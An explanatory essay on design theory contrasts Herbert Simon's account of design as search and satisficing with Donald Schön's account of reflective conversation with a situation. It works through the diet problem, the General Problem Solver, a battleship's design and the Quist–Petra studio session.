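# Simon's rational problem-solving and Schön's reflective practice as accounts of design

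## The two accounts and why they are contrasted

Design theory is the study of what people do when they plan something that does not yet exist, such as a teapot, a bridge or a hospital routine. Two accounts have shaped much of it. Herbert Simon (1916–2001), an American social scientist and computer scientist, described design as problem solving, a search among possible solutions for one that meets the requirements. Donald Schön (1930–1997), an American philosopher who taught at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), described it as a conversation between a designer and a situation, during which the designer works out what the problem is. Both men included the work of doctors, managers and town planners in design, so their disagreement applies to most work in which somebody has to decide what to make and how to tell whether it is good.

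Suppose a family asks an architect for a house. The family has two children, a grandmother who will move in, a sloping plot and a budget.

In Simon's account, an architect designing a family's house has a loosely specified problem to solve, an example he uses in *The Structure of Ill Structured Problems* (1973). The family's wishes rule out some houses but leave far too many to examine, so she divides the job into smaller ones, such as a floor plan and a heating system. She draws on her training and reference books to decide what each part must satisfy, then works on it until she finds a solution that does. The list of requirements grows as she works. She ends with a house that is good enough by the tests she has applied, without knowing whether a better one was possible.

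On Schön's account, she has a family, a slope and some money but no defined problem yet, so she must first decide what about them needs attention. She might start by treating the job as fitting rooms to an awkward hillside. She draws the rooms stepping down the slope, then notices that the grandmother's bedroom is two flights below the kitchen. She could patch the plan, or she could decide that the job is really about three generations living together and that the slope is a chance to give the grandmother her own front door. Seeing the job that way changes which drawings count as good.

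Simon and Schön differ over how much of a design problem exists before the designer starts drawing, and over what kind of thinking supplies the rest. An observer could not tell from her sketches and crossings-out which account is right.

### Simon and the limits of rationality

Simon began researching administrative organisations around 1940, then moved into economics, psychology and eventually design. With Allen Newell, his collaborator for decades, he built the General Problem Solver, a program that tried to solve problems by generating possible steps and testing the results. He won the Nobel prize in economics in 1978, according to Information Philosopher's *Herbert Simon*.

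Across all the fields he worked in, Simon disputed economists' traditional assumption that a person knows the relevant options, has stable preferences and can calculate which option serves them best. In *The Sciences of the Artificial*, Simon (1996) objected that this assumption makes "economic man" so skilful that his behaviour can reveal only what his surroundings demand of him, not how he thinks. Real people adapt imperfectly, and Simon thought that a science of their behaviour had to begin from those imperfections, which he called the limits of rationality. He called one common way of working within these limits satisficing, which means accepting the first option that meets a set standard instead of looking for the best one, as an architect does when she stops at a floor plan that works.

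*The Sciences of the Artificial* grew out of lectures that Simon gave at MIT in 1968 and was first published in 1969. The second edition, in 1981, added three chapters based on lectures he gave at Berkeley in 1980, and the third, in 1996, added one on complexity. Simon's 1973 paper on house design came out between the first two editions. It matters to this dispute because in it he addressed the messy cases directly.

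The book also contains the most quoted definition of design, in which anyone who works out a course of action aimed at "changing existing situations into preferred ones" is designing. Simon's definition includes engineering, medicine, business, architecture and even painting, because they deal with how things might be, while natural science deals with how things are. Huppatz (2015), in *Revisiting Herbert Simon's 'Science of Design'*, describes its appeal to design theorists, who wanted scientific standing for their subject and the widest possible idea of who counts as a designer. But a definition that covers both a prescription and a cathedral explains very little about how anyone arrives at either. It also takes the word "preferred" for granted, leaving open who prefers the new situation and when they came to prefer it.

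Simon also had a practical complaint: professional schools had nearly given up teaching design, the skill at the centre of professional work. After the Second World War, he thought, engineering schools had turned into schools of physics and mathematics, and medical schools into schools of biology. They wanted academic respectability, and the older teaching about design looked soft and recipe-like compared with the sciences. He proposed a teachable science of design that would be as rigorous as physics. Galle (2011), in *Foundational and instrumental design theory*, lists some of what Simon wanted on the syllabus: utility theory (the study of how to score outcomes by how much someone wants them), statistical decision theory, computer methods of optimisation and formal logic.

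In Simon's account, a problem space is the set of states a problem solver can represent, together with the moves between them, such as the positions and legal moves in chess. A criterion is a test that a proposed design has to pass. A well-structured problem has a definite test for solutions and a problem space that someone can represent in advance. An ill-structured problem lacks at least one of these. Simon treats the difference as one of degree, with a river-crossing puzzle near the well-structured end and the family's house near the ill-structured end.

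### Schön and technical rationality

Schön also thought that American professional schools had gone wrong, but he blamed something close to what Simon was prescribing. In *From Technical Rationality to Reflection-in-Action*, the second chapter of *The Reflective Practitioner*, Schön (1983) used the term "technical rationality" for the view that professional work applies scientific knowledge to reach given ends. On this view, a doctor differs from a folk healer because medicine draws on physiology and pathology, and the doctor's expertise does not include deciding what the patient should want.

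The view ranks basic science highest, then the applied science derived from it, and last the skills of dealing with an actual client. Schön found the same order in medical schools, which taught two years of basic science before students learned much in the clinic and gave researchers higher status than practitioners.

Schön traced the ranking to positivism, the nineteenth-century doctrine that empirical science is the only source of real knowledge about the world. Its twentieth-century heirs in the Vienna Circle, a group of philosophers and scientists, held that a statement has meaning only if logic or observation can settle it. Neither seems able to settle the practical question "How ought I to act?" According to Schön, positivists responded by treating practical knowledge as knowledge of which means lead to which ends. If everyone agrees about the ends, how to act becomes a factual question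 that experiments can answer. The Second World War then seemed to confirm this view, because the Manhattan Project had a clear objective and enormous resources, and it succeeded. Schön covers three centuries of history in a few pages, and a historian would want more evidence before tracing the medical curriculum to Auguste Comte. Schön's argument doesn't depend on this history, however, because it rests on the condition that everyone agrees about the ends.

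Some of his contemporaries accepted that the proviso often fails, but thought it failed only in certain professions. The sociologist Nathan Glazer held that medicine, law and business have unambiguous ends (health, success in litigation, profit) and can therefore build up systematic knowledge, while social work and town planning have shifting ends and cannot. Schön answered that the major professions have the same problem. Doctors know how to keep patients alive on kidney dialysis, but the demand exceeds what a country is willing to pay for, and physiology cannot settle who should go without. He noted similarly that mathematical models, which became popular after the war, had worked for inventory control and logistics but had mostly disappointed in housing policy and criminal justice, where the problems were less clearly defined.

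Schön used the example of building a road to show what he thought was missing. Once planners have decided which road to build, they may well have techniques for building it. But deciding which road to build involves geography, money and politics all at once, and if the finished road destroys a neighbourhood, the planners have to work out what the problem is again. Schön called this earlier work problem setting, in which people name what they will attend to in a situation and frame the context in which they will attend to it. Technical problem solving cannot start without it, and he insisted that it is "not itself a technical problem". He argued from illustrations, which show that such cases exist in every profession he discussed but cannot show how much of a working week they take up.

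Schön's remaining terms describe what a practitioner does when technique is not enough, and the house illustrates them. A frame is a way of seeing a situation that determines what counts as the problem, an option and an improvement; "fitting rooms to a hillside" was one frame and "three generations under one roof" another. A move is a change that a designer makes, on paper or in the world, to see what follows. Schön's moves are closer to experiments than Simon's, which are steps between states in a problem space. Back-talk is Schön's metaphor for the unexpected consequences of a move, which can lead the designer to see the problem differently, as when the architect noticed the bedroom two flights down. Reflection-in-action is rethinking what one is doing, and how one has framed it, while still doing it. A design structure is the architect's representation of the problem together with her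 rules for working on it. Her appreciative system is the set of values and standards by which she judges the result, many of which she could not have listed beforehand.

Schön criticised Simon by name in 1983 and at more length in *The Design Process* (1990). There he summarised Simon's designer as someone who selects the best available means to a set of purposes, and he called the approach radically incomplete.

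### From two books to two paradigms

The pairing of Simon's and Schön's accounts, which neither man set out to create, owes a lot to Kees Dorst, a Dutch design researcher. In *Comparing paradigms for describing design activity*, Dorst and Dijkhuis (1995) compared the two accounts as ways of describing industrial design and asked how close each comes to the activity as designers experience it. Dorst's doctoral thesis at Delft, *Describing Design: A Comparison of Paradigms*, followed in 1997. He called Simon's side the rational problem-solving paradigm and Schön's the reflective practice paradigm, and these names remained in use. The two paradigms never had equal influence. As late as 2006, in *Design Problems and Design Paradoxes*, Dorst described problem solving as the normal language of the field, even among people who had doubts about it.

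The historian of science Thomas Kuhn used "paradigm" for the shared assumptions and model cases that guide what a scientific community studies and what it accepts as a good answer. Calling the two accounts paradigms therefore implies that they differ in their basic assumptions, as well as in which stages of the work they stress. In *The Problem of Design Problems*, Dorst describes the designer in the problem-solving paradigm as a processor of information who faces an objective world, where the structure of the task determines how she can represent and tackle it. In the reflective paradigm, she is a person with a history and feelings who partly constructs the reality she works in, so the problem gets its structure from her framing. Her knowledge in the problem-solving paradigm is largely of facts and procedures that she could write down, while in the reflective paradigm much of it is skill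 that shows only when she uses it.

Dorst uses "paradigm" in a weaker sense than Kuhn. Dorst thinks that the first paradigm describes some design activities well and the second describes others, and research on working designers can support or undermine that claim. If the word had Kuhn's full meaning, the dispute would be hard to settle, because each side would have its own idea of what counts as evidence.

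The labels have also made it easy to caricature Simon as an optimiser who assumes that the client's goals are fixed, that somebody can write down all the options, and that the designer computes the best one. The blog post *Theories of design* points out the irony, since Simon won a Nobel prize for arguing that people cannot be perfectly rational. The caricature has some basis in the syllabus he wanted, which leans heavily on optimisation and includes a textbook exercise that Schön quoted against him. But the architect Simon describes in his 1973 paper is nothing like an optimiser. Simon wrote that the client's goals remain "quite incompletely specified" even after long talks with the architect, and that architects multiply the client's budget by 1.5 or 2 before accepting it as a constraint. He even said, with what he considered only slight exaggeration, that there are no well-structured problems,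 only ill-structured ones that somebody has formalised.

Simon and Schön agree that problems are seldom complete at the start, so their disagreement is narrower than the slogans suggest. Simon held that completing a problem takes the same kinds of process as solving it. Schön thought it takes something more, because a designer who sets a problem is also choosing what to care about.

That remaining disagreement bears on artificial intelligence. In his 1973 paper in the journal *Artificial Intelligence*, Simon asked whether a program could do the architect's job. But people also design AI systems, and somebody has to decide what a system should do, such as when a chatbot should refuse a request or how hard it should press a user who is mistaken about a medicine. If those ends can be fully listed as criteria beforehand, engineers can build and test the system without settling any question of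 value, and whoever wrote the list answers for the values. Under technical rationality, the work is supposed to be divided this way. If the ends take shape only as people build the system and see what it does, engineers will be making choices about values during technical work, whether or not anybody meant them to.

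## How design works as search

The idea that some people can settle the ends while others work out the means is most convincing when a computer could work out the means alone. Simon uses such a case, the diet problem, in the fifth chapter of *The Sciences of the Artificial*, before he turns to designs that nobody could compute. The problem is to find the cheapest combination of foods that meets a person's nutritional needs.

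### A problem with everything supplied

The diet problem belongs to linear programming, a branch of mathematics for finding the best mix of quantities when costs and benefits grow in proportion to the amounts. The American mathematician George Dantzig, whom some call the father of the subject, developed the simplex algorithm for such problems in 1947 (Conversable Economist, *When George Dantzig Optimized His Personal Diet Problem*, 2025). Dantzig (1990) recalled that he was trying to mechanise the US air force's planning, and that his model needed an objective function "to drive the system". This is the one quantity that the calculation makes as small or as large as possible. Without it, a planner may have many workable plans and no reason to choose between them.

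Simon divides the diet problem into four parts. The command variables are what the designer controls, here the amount of each food. The fixed parameters are facts she cannot change, such as prices and nutritional content. The constraints are limits that every acceptable diet must meet, and the utility function ranks the diets, here from cheapest to most expensive.

A version with two foods fits on a scrap of paper. A portion of beans supplies 20 g of protein and 300 kcal and costs 1.00. A portion of bread supplies 10 g and 300 kcal and costs 0.60. The eater needs at least 80 g of protein and 1,800 kcal a day, and may not exceed 2,000 kcal. With *x* portions of beans and *y* of bread, neither of them negative, the task is to make the cost *x* + 0.6*y* as small as possible while satisfying:

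- protein: 20*x* + 10*y* ≥ 80
- energy: 1,800 ≤ 300*x* + 300*y* ≤ 2,000

Any six portions supply 1,800 kcal, and bread is cheaper, so six portions of bread are a sensible start. They cost 3.60 but supply only 60 g of protein. Swapping a portion of bread for one of beans adds 10 g of protein and raises the cost by 0.40, so two swaps make up the shortfall. The result is two portions of beans and four of bread, which cost 4.40.

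Pricing the nutrients separately proves that no cheaper diet exists. If every 10 g of protein has a notional price of 0.40 and every 300 kcal a price of 0.20, the nutrients in a portion of beans are worth 1.00 and those in a portion of bread 0.60, exactly what the two foods cost. Any adequate diet contains at least eight lots of protein and six lots of energy, so it must cost at least 8 × 0.40 + 6 × 0.20 = 4.40. At the same prices, requiring another 10 g of protein would add 0.40 to the minimum cost.

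The problem is easy because someone has listed the foods, the facts about them and the meaning of "enough" before the calculation starts. Dantzig found out how much depends on the list when he tried the method on his own diet. The first answer reportedly included an absurd amount of vinegar, though the story may be exaggerated. He took vinegar off the list, and the next answer included about 200 bouillon cubes a day. The calculations were correct, but Dantzig had presumably wanted food he could bear to eat all along and hadn't thought to say so until he saw the vinegar.

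### When the options have to be constructed

An architect has no list of possible houses to choose from, so she has to devise each option before she can judge it. The simplest method is generate-and-test, in which she produces a candidate, checks it against the requirements, and produces another if it fails.

Suppose a cook who doesn't know linear programming has the same two foods and decides that any adequate diet under 5.00 will do. She tries six portions of bread and finds too little protein. She then tries three portions of each food, which supply 90 g of protein and 1,800 kcal for 4.80, and stops. By satisficing in this way, she pays 0.40 more than necessary, but she examines only two diets and doesn't have to prove that no better one exists.

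Simon granted that nobody would settle for good enough if the best were equally easy to find. The best design is seldom that easy to find, because the architect would have to compare her house with houses she has not thought of. Simon also expected people's aspirations to rise when good options are plentiful and fall when they are scarce, so what the architect accepts as good enough depends partly on what her search has already found.

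Satisficing gives the designer a rule for when to stop, but she still needs a way to find options worth testing. If a house involved only ten decisions with ten options each, there would be ten billion combinations, and an architect who checked one every second would need more than 300 years to check them all. The General Problem Solver (GPS), the program that Simon built with Newell, reduced the search by choosing steps that would remove a difference between the current state and the goal, a method they called means-ends analysis.

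Simon's 1973 paper lists five inputs that GPS needed before it could start. Moving a piano from a third-floor flat to a house across town illustrates them. The first is a description of the solution or a test for it, here that the piano is standing in the new living room. The second is a vocabulary for describing states, such as which building the piano is at, which floor it is on and whether it is in the van. The third is a set of operators, which are actions that turn one state into another, with the conditions under which each one works. The movers can lower the piano by hoist, load it from the pavement, or drive it across town once it is in the van. The fourth is a list of differences, such as "wrong address" or "wrong floor", with tests for detecting them. The fifth is a table that links each difference to the operators that might remove it.

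GPS would first compare the current state with the goal and find that the piano is at the wrong address. The table links that difference to driving, but driving only helps if the piano is in the van, so getting it there becomes a subgoal. Loading requires the piano to be on the pavement, so getting it down from the third floor becomes another subgoal, which the hoist can achieve immediately. GPS would thus work back from the goal to the movers' first action without considering every action available to them.

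The method has trouble when a necessary step increases the difference between the current state and the goal. In the missionaries-and-cannibals puzzle, three missionaries and three cannibals must cross a river in a boat that holds two, and the cannibals may never outnumber the missionaries on a bank where there are any missionaries. Halfway through, two people have to row back to the side they came from. Someone also has to write all five inputs, and GPS can only detect the differences on its list. If nobody lists "out of tune", it will stop when the piano reaches the living room, even if the piano is untuned.

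### The six marks of a well-structured problem

Any problem that somebody has prepared for GPS looks well structured. Simon asked how many problems really are, and began with six requirements that people had proposed at one time or another:

1. There is a definite criterion for testing any proposed solution, and a machine could apply it.
2. At least one problem space can represent the starting state, the goal and every other state that the solver might reach or consider.
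3. A problem space can also represent the steps between states, including steps that the solver might consider but the rules forbid.
4. One or more problem spaces can represent anything that the solver might learn about the problem.
5. If the solver acts on the outside world, the problem space reflects the effects of those actions with complete accuracy.
6. All of this is practicable, so the solver can do the computing and find the information with a reasonable amount of effort.

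Simon thought it was impossible to define a well-structured problem, so he did not offer the list as a definition. A problem is well structured to the extent that it has some or all of the six marks. The sixth makes this depend on who is solving the problem, since an amount of computing that is reasonable for a large machine may be far too much for a person with a pencil.

Proving a theorem in formal logic seems certain to qualify as a well-structured problem. A mechanical proof checker supplies the test, and there is no outside world to misrepresent. But a person looking for a proof may go beyond the official rules by working backwards from a formula she has not proved, drawing up a truth table, or borrowing the outline of a proof that seems similar. If the problem space must contain all these resources from the start, theorem proving fails the fourth mark, because some of them only occur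 to her along the way. It can also fail the sixth, since Simon noted that the theorem-proving programs of his time usually got lost in enormous spaces when the theorem was hard. When people said that the programs lacked ingenuity, he replied that ingenuity generally means bringing in knowledge from outside the original problem space.

Chess has the same difficulties, and its test for a solution adds another. In principle every position has a best move, but no player can calculate far enough to identify it, so a program chooses the move that scores highest on an approximate measure of the resulting position. That score is a prediction about a real game, in which the opponent may do something else. Chess programs were weak in 1973 and now beat every human player, but nobody has calculated the game to the end. A program still has to recalculate when the opponent replies, and it cannot take back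 a move on the real board. Simon concluded that chess is well structured "in the small", while a player considers one move, and ill structured "in the large", over a whole game in which she must keep redefining the problem.

Critics could take this as an admission that the real thinking lies in giving a problem its structure, and that the rest is routine. Newell and Simon replied that, if so, someone working through a series of similar puzzles would find only the first one a problem, because she would already have the structure for the others. Their reply shows that solving a structured problem takes real work, but it leaves open how much work the structuring takes. Simon conceded that much of the effort goes into structuring and only a fraction into solving.

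### The architect's house

If chess is partly ill structured, methods that work on it already cope with some lack of structure and might cope with more. Simon tested this idea on an architect designing a house, assuming that she is trying to be creative rather than using a standard plan. Her problem has none of the marks of a well-structured problem in any useful sense. Its problem space would have to include geodesic domes and A-frames, walls of granite, camel hide or ice, and every order in which she might do the work. Her drawings and models predict the finished building only roughly. Frank Lloyd Wright presumably did not intend his roofs to leak, but they often did, and nobody predicted that New York's air would change the colour of the Seagram Building.

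Simon used an example from music to explain how people work under such conditions. The psychologist Walter Reitman had studied a composer who thought aloud while writing a fugue. The composer began with almost no constraints except that the piece should be a fugue, which Reitman called an open constraint because it was only partly specified. Other constraints appeared as the work went on. The composer divided the fugue into an exposition, a development and a conclusion, and then divided the exposition into thematic material and material to set against it. Each new part brought its own requirements.

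Simon thought that an architect breaks down "house" in much the same way. She divides it into a floor plan and a structure, the structure into supports, roofing, sheathing and utilities, and the utilities into plumbing, heating and electrical systems. The more distinguished she is, the fewer requirements for these parts people expect the client to supply. She draws the rest from her memory and handbooks as she works on each part. When she thinks about the heating, she remembers that it must keep the rooms at 70 degrees Fahrenheit when it is −5 outside, and that the walls will lose heat at a rate she can look up. She also recalls the available fuels and ways of distributing the heat. She now has a short list of options and a way to test them, so for an hour or two her problem is much like the diet problem.

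Dividing up the work makes the search manageable. If the ten decisions in the earlier example were independent, the architect could settle them one at a time and examine 100 options instead of ten billion. But the parts of a house affect one another, so she relies on her training to divide the work where the connections are weakest, and to settle early the things that affect everything else, such as the general style. The order of work also affects the result. An architect who starts with the façade will design a different house from one who starts with the rooms, even if neither chose a style. Simon can therefore explain some differences in style without assuming that the architects wanted different things.

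### A problem space that keeps changing

Simon drew a diagram of how these pieces fit together. The immediate problem space is at the centre and holds the goals, constraints, specifications and ways of generating options currently in use. A problem solver like GPS works on this space as though it were complete. A "noticing and evoking" mechanism sits beside it, with access to long-term memory and to the outside world, including the architect's own drawings. When this mechanism recognises a familiar feature, it retrieves whatever is associated with that feature in long-term memory and adds it to the problem space or substitutes it for something already there. It can interrupt the problem solver to make this change, and the problem solver then continues with a slightly different problem.

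The family's house on the slope illustrates one turn of this cycle. At first the architect's problem space contains the rooms, the slope and the budget. The stairs in her sketch remind her of elderly clients who struggled with stairs, so she adds the constraint that the grandmother's bedroom and the kitchen should be on the same level. If she also remembers houses with a separate flat for a grandparent, she can consider giving the grandmother her own front door. She is solving a fairly definite problem at every moment, though nobody had to list the constraint or the option at the start.

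Simon's reason for this arrangement is that the problem solver is serial, meaning it can handle only a few items at a time. Almost everything an architect knows is irrelevant to what she is doing in any given minute. Simon questioned where all the relevant knowledge could be gathered at the outset to produce a complete problem space that never changes. Even if it were gathered, the architect would still have to find the right item at the right moment, and to an observer her shifts of attention would look like changes to the problem.

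Experiments with chess players support the idea that experts work by recognition. Simon describes studies by the Dutch psychologist Adriaan de Groot and others, in which players saw a position from a real game for about five seconds and then tried to reconstruct it. Masters placed 20 or more pieces almost without error, while weak players got hardly any right. When the same number of pieces were arranged at random, the masters did only slightly better than the weak players. Exceptional visual memory would have helped with both kinds of board, so the masters were probably recognising familiar groups of pieces. Simon thought that a player who recognises a standard opening recalls the positions of about a dozen pieces at once. The experiments are good evidence that experts store many patterns, but weaker evidence that an architect retrieves her requirements in the same way, because a requirement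 is about what ought to be the case and a chess pattern is only about where the pieces are.

New information can also come from outside, as in Simon's example of a robot moving through a real environment. The robot's internal model leaves out most of the detail around it and predicts the effects of its actions imperfectly, so it keeps encountering things the model did not contain. It can revise the model each time and continue with the new version, as the architect does with what she remembers. Simon called a revision "adaptation" or "feedback" if it was brief and reversible, and "learning" if it was more or less permanent.

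He concluded that programs would need no new kind of mechanism to deal with ill-structured problems, a claim that later drew objections. Early programs already had a simple form of the cycle. The chess program that Newell, Cliff Shaw and Simon published in 1958 had separate move generators for goals such as controlling the centre and keeping the king safe, and each proposed moves only when the position contained features relevant to its goal. Simon admitted that such programs lacked a very large memory to draw on. After four more decades of research, Reed (2015) compared puzzles, classroom exercises and design problems in *The Structure of Ill-Structured (and Well-Structured) Problems Revisited*. He agreed that the same information-processing principles apply to all of them, but differently as problems become less structured. Design problems are at the least structured end of this range,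 so his qualification leaves plenty of room for disagreement about them.

### The battleship

Nobody can watch the architect's memory at work, so Simon might have made her thinking sound tidier than it is. He answered this doubt with a case in which much of the process happens in offices and on paper. He quoted at length Sir Oswyn Murray, a senior official at the British Admiralty, who had described in 1923 how the navy designed a new battleship.

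The First Sea Lord and his assistant first stated in general terms what they wanted, including the ship's speed, range, guns and armour. The Director of Naval Construction turned this into several provisional schemes, with forecasts of size and cost, and the Sea Lords agreed on the general lines of the ship. His constructors sketched the hull. The Engineer-in-Chief then placed the engines, shafts and funnels, while the Director of Naval Ordnance positioned the guns and magazines. Specialists in torpedoes and electrical engineering followed, and after them those responsible for boats, anchors, wireless and navigation. About fourteen departments had a say in the final arrangements.

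The navy draws on its departments' knowledge as the architect draws on long-term memory. The ordnance staff, for example, know what a magazine requires and supply that knowledge when the design needs it. Each department has a fairly well-structured task once it knows the overall specifications, although the larger tasks must first be divided further. The project as a whole has none of the six marks of a well-structured problem. A game of chess and the architect's house are also ill structured as a whole, although their smaller parts are well structured.

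Murray thought the most difficult and interesting stage came near the end, when the departments discovered that their requirements overlapped and that the ship could not have the best of everything. At round-table conferences, they agreed on the compromises that would "least impair the value of the ship". The diet problem had a price for every food and one total to minimise, but nobody at the Admiralty had a formula for exchanging armour against speed, so the people at the conferences had to decide what made a battleship valuable. Simon treated this stage as either a search for changes that would keep most of the criteria satisfied or a decision to sacrifice some criteria for others. He did not explain how the officers knew which ones to sacrifice. Murray was also describing how the departments were meant to cooperate, and as an administrator writing about his own organisation, he probably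 made the meetings sound more orderly than they were.

### What the process can miss

Simon acknowledged that the architect can undo her own earlier solutions because she deals with one part at a time. She might choose a boiler to suit modest windows, then enlarge the windows a month later to improve the view. If she has forgotten why she chose that boiler, the house will be cold. The finished design may pass every test she remembers to apply at the end and still violate a requirement it met halfway through, and she may never find out. The Admiralty was more careful about this than an architect working alone, because each department could object when a later change spoiled its part of the ship.

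The designer's habits of perception also limit what she can notice. People understand new information by fitting it to ideas they already have, and Simon thought this strongly tended to preserve the existing version of a problem. He wrote that "the world as perceived is better structured than the raw world outside". An architect who thinks of the job as fitting rooms to a hillside will tend to see each difficulty as another fact about the hillside. Simon later considered design without final goals, but in the 1973 paper he treated this tendency as a limitation and did not explain how a designer escapes it.

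Some criteria, which Simon called dormant, never enter the design process. The architect would have accepted them as proper tests of the house if anyone had mentioned them, but nothing in the brief, the drawings or her memory brought them to mind. Satisficing does not reveal them, because she stops when the design passes the tests she has thought of, and checking it more carefully against those tests will not show her that one is missing. A larger organisation has more people to think of criteria, but each department raises its own concerns, and a concern that belongs to none of them can go unmentioned. Dantzig saw at once what he had left out because his program's answer was so absurd. An architect whose plans look sensible gets no such warning, and the family may be the first to discover the missing criterion, after they have moved in.

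## How design works as a conversation with the situation

Schön put discoveries like Dantzig's vinegar at the centre of design. In his account, a designer learns much of what matters by making something that surprises her, and drawing lets her encounter many of these surprises before construction begins.

### Skilled routine and surprise

Most professional work brings no surprises. A competent architect places doors and windows without much deliberation. Schön called this kind of skill knowing-in-action, which is knowledge that people show in what they do but usually cannot put into words. *From Technical Rationality to Reflection-in-Action* gives the example of an accountant who can pick out the important facts in a complicated balance sheet within minutes or even seconds, too fast to follow his own reasoning.

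Schön also borrowed an observation from Geoffrey Vickers, the British writer from whom he took the term "appreciative system". Vickers noticed that people can describe a departure from a norm far more clearly than the norm itself. An architect may see immediately that a staircase is too cramped for a house and still be unable to say what would make one generous enough. If many of her standards are like this, she will be able to list only a few of them before she has drawn anything.

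People follow a routine until it produces something unexpected. Schön illustrated what can happen next with an experiment by the psychologists Bärbel Inhelder and Annette Karmiloff-Smith, who asked children to balance wooden blocks on a metal bar. Some blocks had a weight at one end, which was not always obvious. Children of six and seven began by placing every block at its midpoint, as if things always balanced in the middle. When a weighted block would not balance, some children put it back at the midpoint more carefully, and eventually said the task was impossible. Others, generally aged seven or eight, began to move the weighted blocks off centre, pausing often. Eventually they lifted each block to feel where the weight was before placing it.

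The children who gave up treated each failure as a mistake in placing the block, while the others came to treat it as evidence about how blocks balance. Schön used the more successful children as an example of reflection-in-action. He thought many professionals behave more like the children who gave up, because after years of similar cases they stop noticing whatever does not fit their categories. A lawyer may reflect in action for seconds in a courtroom or for several months in an antitrust case, as long as her thinking can still affect the outcome.

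Suppose an architect encounters a surprise that she cannot handle with her usual routine. She sets a problem by naming and framing, makes a move, usually by drawing something, and looks for "back-talk", the consequences of that move. If she can accept or repair them, she makes another move within the same frame. If the consequences suggest that she has been working on the wrong problem, she reframes it and starts again. In a 1992 talk, Schön reduced this cycle to seeing, moving and seeing again.

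In Schön and Bennett's *Reflective Conversation with Materials* (1996), an interview about design, Schön distinguished back-talk from ordinary feedback. Ordinary feedback is like learning that a car is drifting slightly to the left, while back-talk can change a designer's understanding of what the product is. His example was Scotch Tape, which he said 3M first sold for mending books so that people could avoid the cost of replacing them. Customers also used it to wrap parcels, hang posters and put their hair up in rollers. Using the tape in hair was neither a success nor a failure by the company's original test, but 3M learned from its customers that the product was not what it had thought. It went on to make tapes for setting hair, binding splints and marking roads.

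### Petra and the awkward slope

Schön's fullest example of the cycle is a conversation of about twenty minutes between an architecture teacher, Quist, and his student Petra. He reproduced and analysed it in *Design as a Reflective Conversation with the Situation*, the third chapter of *The Reflective Practitioner*. Quist had given his students a site and specifications for an elementary school, and after several weeks of work Petra was stuck.

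She had already made one useful change. Her six classrooms were too small to do much with, so she had joined them in pairs to make three L-shaped units. This put the first grade next to the second, the third next to the fourth and the fifth next to the sixth, which she said was closer to what she wanted educationally anyway. But when she tried to "butt" the shape of the building into the contours of the slope, it did not fit.

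Quist laid tracing paper over Petra's sketches and talked as he drew. He thought that she had set herself a problem she could not solve, because the site was too "screwy" to give the building a coherent shape. "You should begin with a discipline, even if it is arbitrary," he told her, and added that she could always break it open later. Her L-shaped classrooms suggested a geometry of parallel lines. He would impose that geometry on the hillside and see what followed.

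Quist set the three classrooms into the slope at different levels. The ground dropped by at most 15 feet along their length, which allowed steps of about five feet between levels. The roof of a lower classroom would rise about five feet above the ground at the next level up. Quist reckoned that five feet was the maximum height of a child at the school and saw that the spaces beside the roofs could become nooks for the children. Neither he nor Petra had mentioned nooks before. He could not have seen the spaces that way if the steps had been much higher or lower.

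Each step in the ground needed a retaining wall, which would also mark the boundary between two levels. Petra had thought of the gallery as a general way through the building, but Quist suggested making it a "soft back area" behind the hard-edged classrooms, like a garden. As he tried out a place for the kindergarten, he noticed that the layout "works slightly with the contours". Petra had tried to start from the fit between building and land and failed, but Quist could now use it to check the new design, which fit the land modestly well. He then extended the gallery so that people could look down from it, and liked the result.

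By this stage Quist was calling the gallery the major thing, "in a very minor way". Petra agreed that the new arrangement made much more sense than her original shape. When they came to the administration block, which in her layout had obstructed the way to the gym, he called its position horrible because it ruined the whole idea, which had emerged only in the previous twenty minutes.

### How Quist judges a move

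Schön found that Quist evaluated his moves in three ways, which he restated as questions in the interview with Bennett:

- Are the consequences desirable?
- Does the design still conform to the implications of earlier moves?
- What new problems or possibilities has the move created?

Quist's decision to cut the classrooms into the slope looked desirable once he saw the nooks it created. It also raised the new problem of how the nooks would open out and whether walls or steps should connect the levels, which he left Petra to investigate.

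Earlier moves limit later ones because the parts of a school depend on one another. Once Petra had decided where the road came in, she knew roughly where cars would turn round, and Quist's placement of the kindergarten indicated where the administration should go. Schön called this a literal logic of design, made up of "if … then" propositions. A designer may break one of these implications, but she should do so knowingly. Quist repeatedly encouraged Petra to soften the geometry, but only after she had established it.

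The three questions can have conflicting answers. Petra found the gallery "awfully cute", but worried about how people would get through the library space beside it. In the diet problem, a single total settles such conflicts, and Schön offered no equivalent. He did distinguish a move as a local experiment from the same move as part of a global experiment that tests the whole frame. The five-foot steps succeeded locally because they made nooks possible. They also supported Quist's new frame, because the resulting layout fitted the land slightly. A move could pass the local test but fail the global one, as a handsome administration block would in the wrong place.

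As Quist worked, he moved from saying what "could" or "might" happen to saying what Petra "should" or "must" do. Schön thought that designers eventually have to make this shift from asking "what if?" to committing to a choice, because each choice leads to further choices and nobody can keep all the branches in mind.

In the conversation, which is Schön's main evidence for his account, Quist came to value things he had not set out to achieve. It is less clear whether they were worth valuing. He assumed that children would enjoy the nooks, and nobody asked whether teachers could see into them. Schön also admitted that Quist's masterful performance hid how designers detect and correct their mistakes. The conversation was also a lesson, and the student had reasons to agree with the teacher.

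### Where frames come from

Quist dismissed the slope as a starting point almost as soon as he saw Petra's drawings. Schön suggested that Quist could do this because he had probably seen and tried many approaches to similar sites, and compared him to a chess master who has a feeling for certain arrangements of pieces. Simon had also used chess masters to explain expertise. In *Designing as Reflexive Conversation with the Materials of a Design Situation* (1992, republished in a journal in 2014), Schön described designers as having a repertoire of prototypes from earlier work. A designer sees the site in terms of a prototype, then sees the prototype differently because of what she finds on the site. Quist drew on a precedent of this kind when he said the gallery was the sort of thing the Finnish architect Alvar Aalto would invent.

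People who design public policy have no physical site to sketch, so for them Schön looked to metaphor in *The Design Process*, his chapter in Howard's *Varieties of Thinking* (1990). He and his colleague Martin Rein had taught students who collected a lot of data about services such as health care and housing but could not turn it into recommendations. Their reports often had the facts in one part and unrelated proposals in another. Schön and Rein asked the students to tell a story about what was wrong with the service and how to fix it, and found that certain stories recurred.

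In one common story, people need several kinds of help that used to be available together but that different specialists now provide in different places. The services are fragmented and clients suffer, so coordinating the services seems the obvious remedy. The word "fragmented" likens the services to a broken bowl, although services do not break as a bowl does. Because a bowl is better whole than in pieces, the comparison implies that someone ought to put the services back together. Schön and Rein called this movement from facts to a recommendation the "normative leap". Schön called a metaphor that supports the leap "generative" because it produces both a description of the situation and a direction for improving it.

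Schön tested the metaphor by replacing it with another, in which services grow up as children do, at first depending on one another and later becoming independent. The same separate offices would then look like a sign of progress, and combining them could seem like a step backwards.

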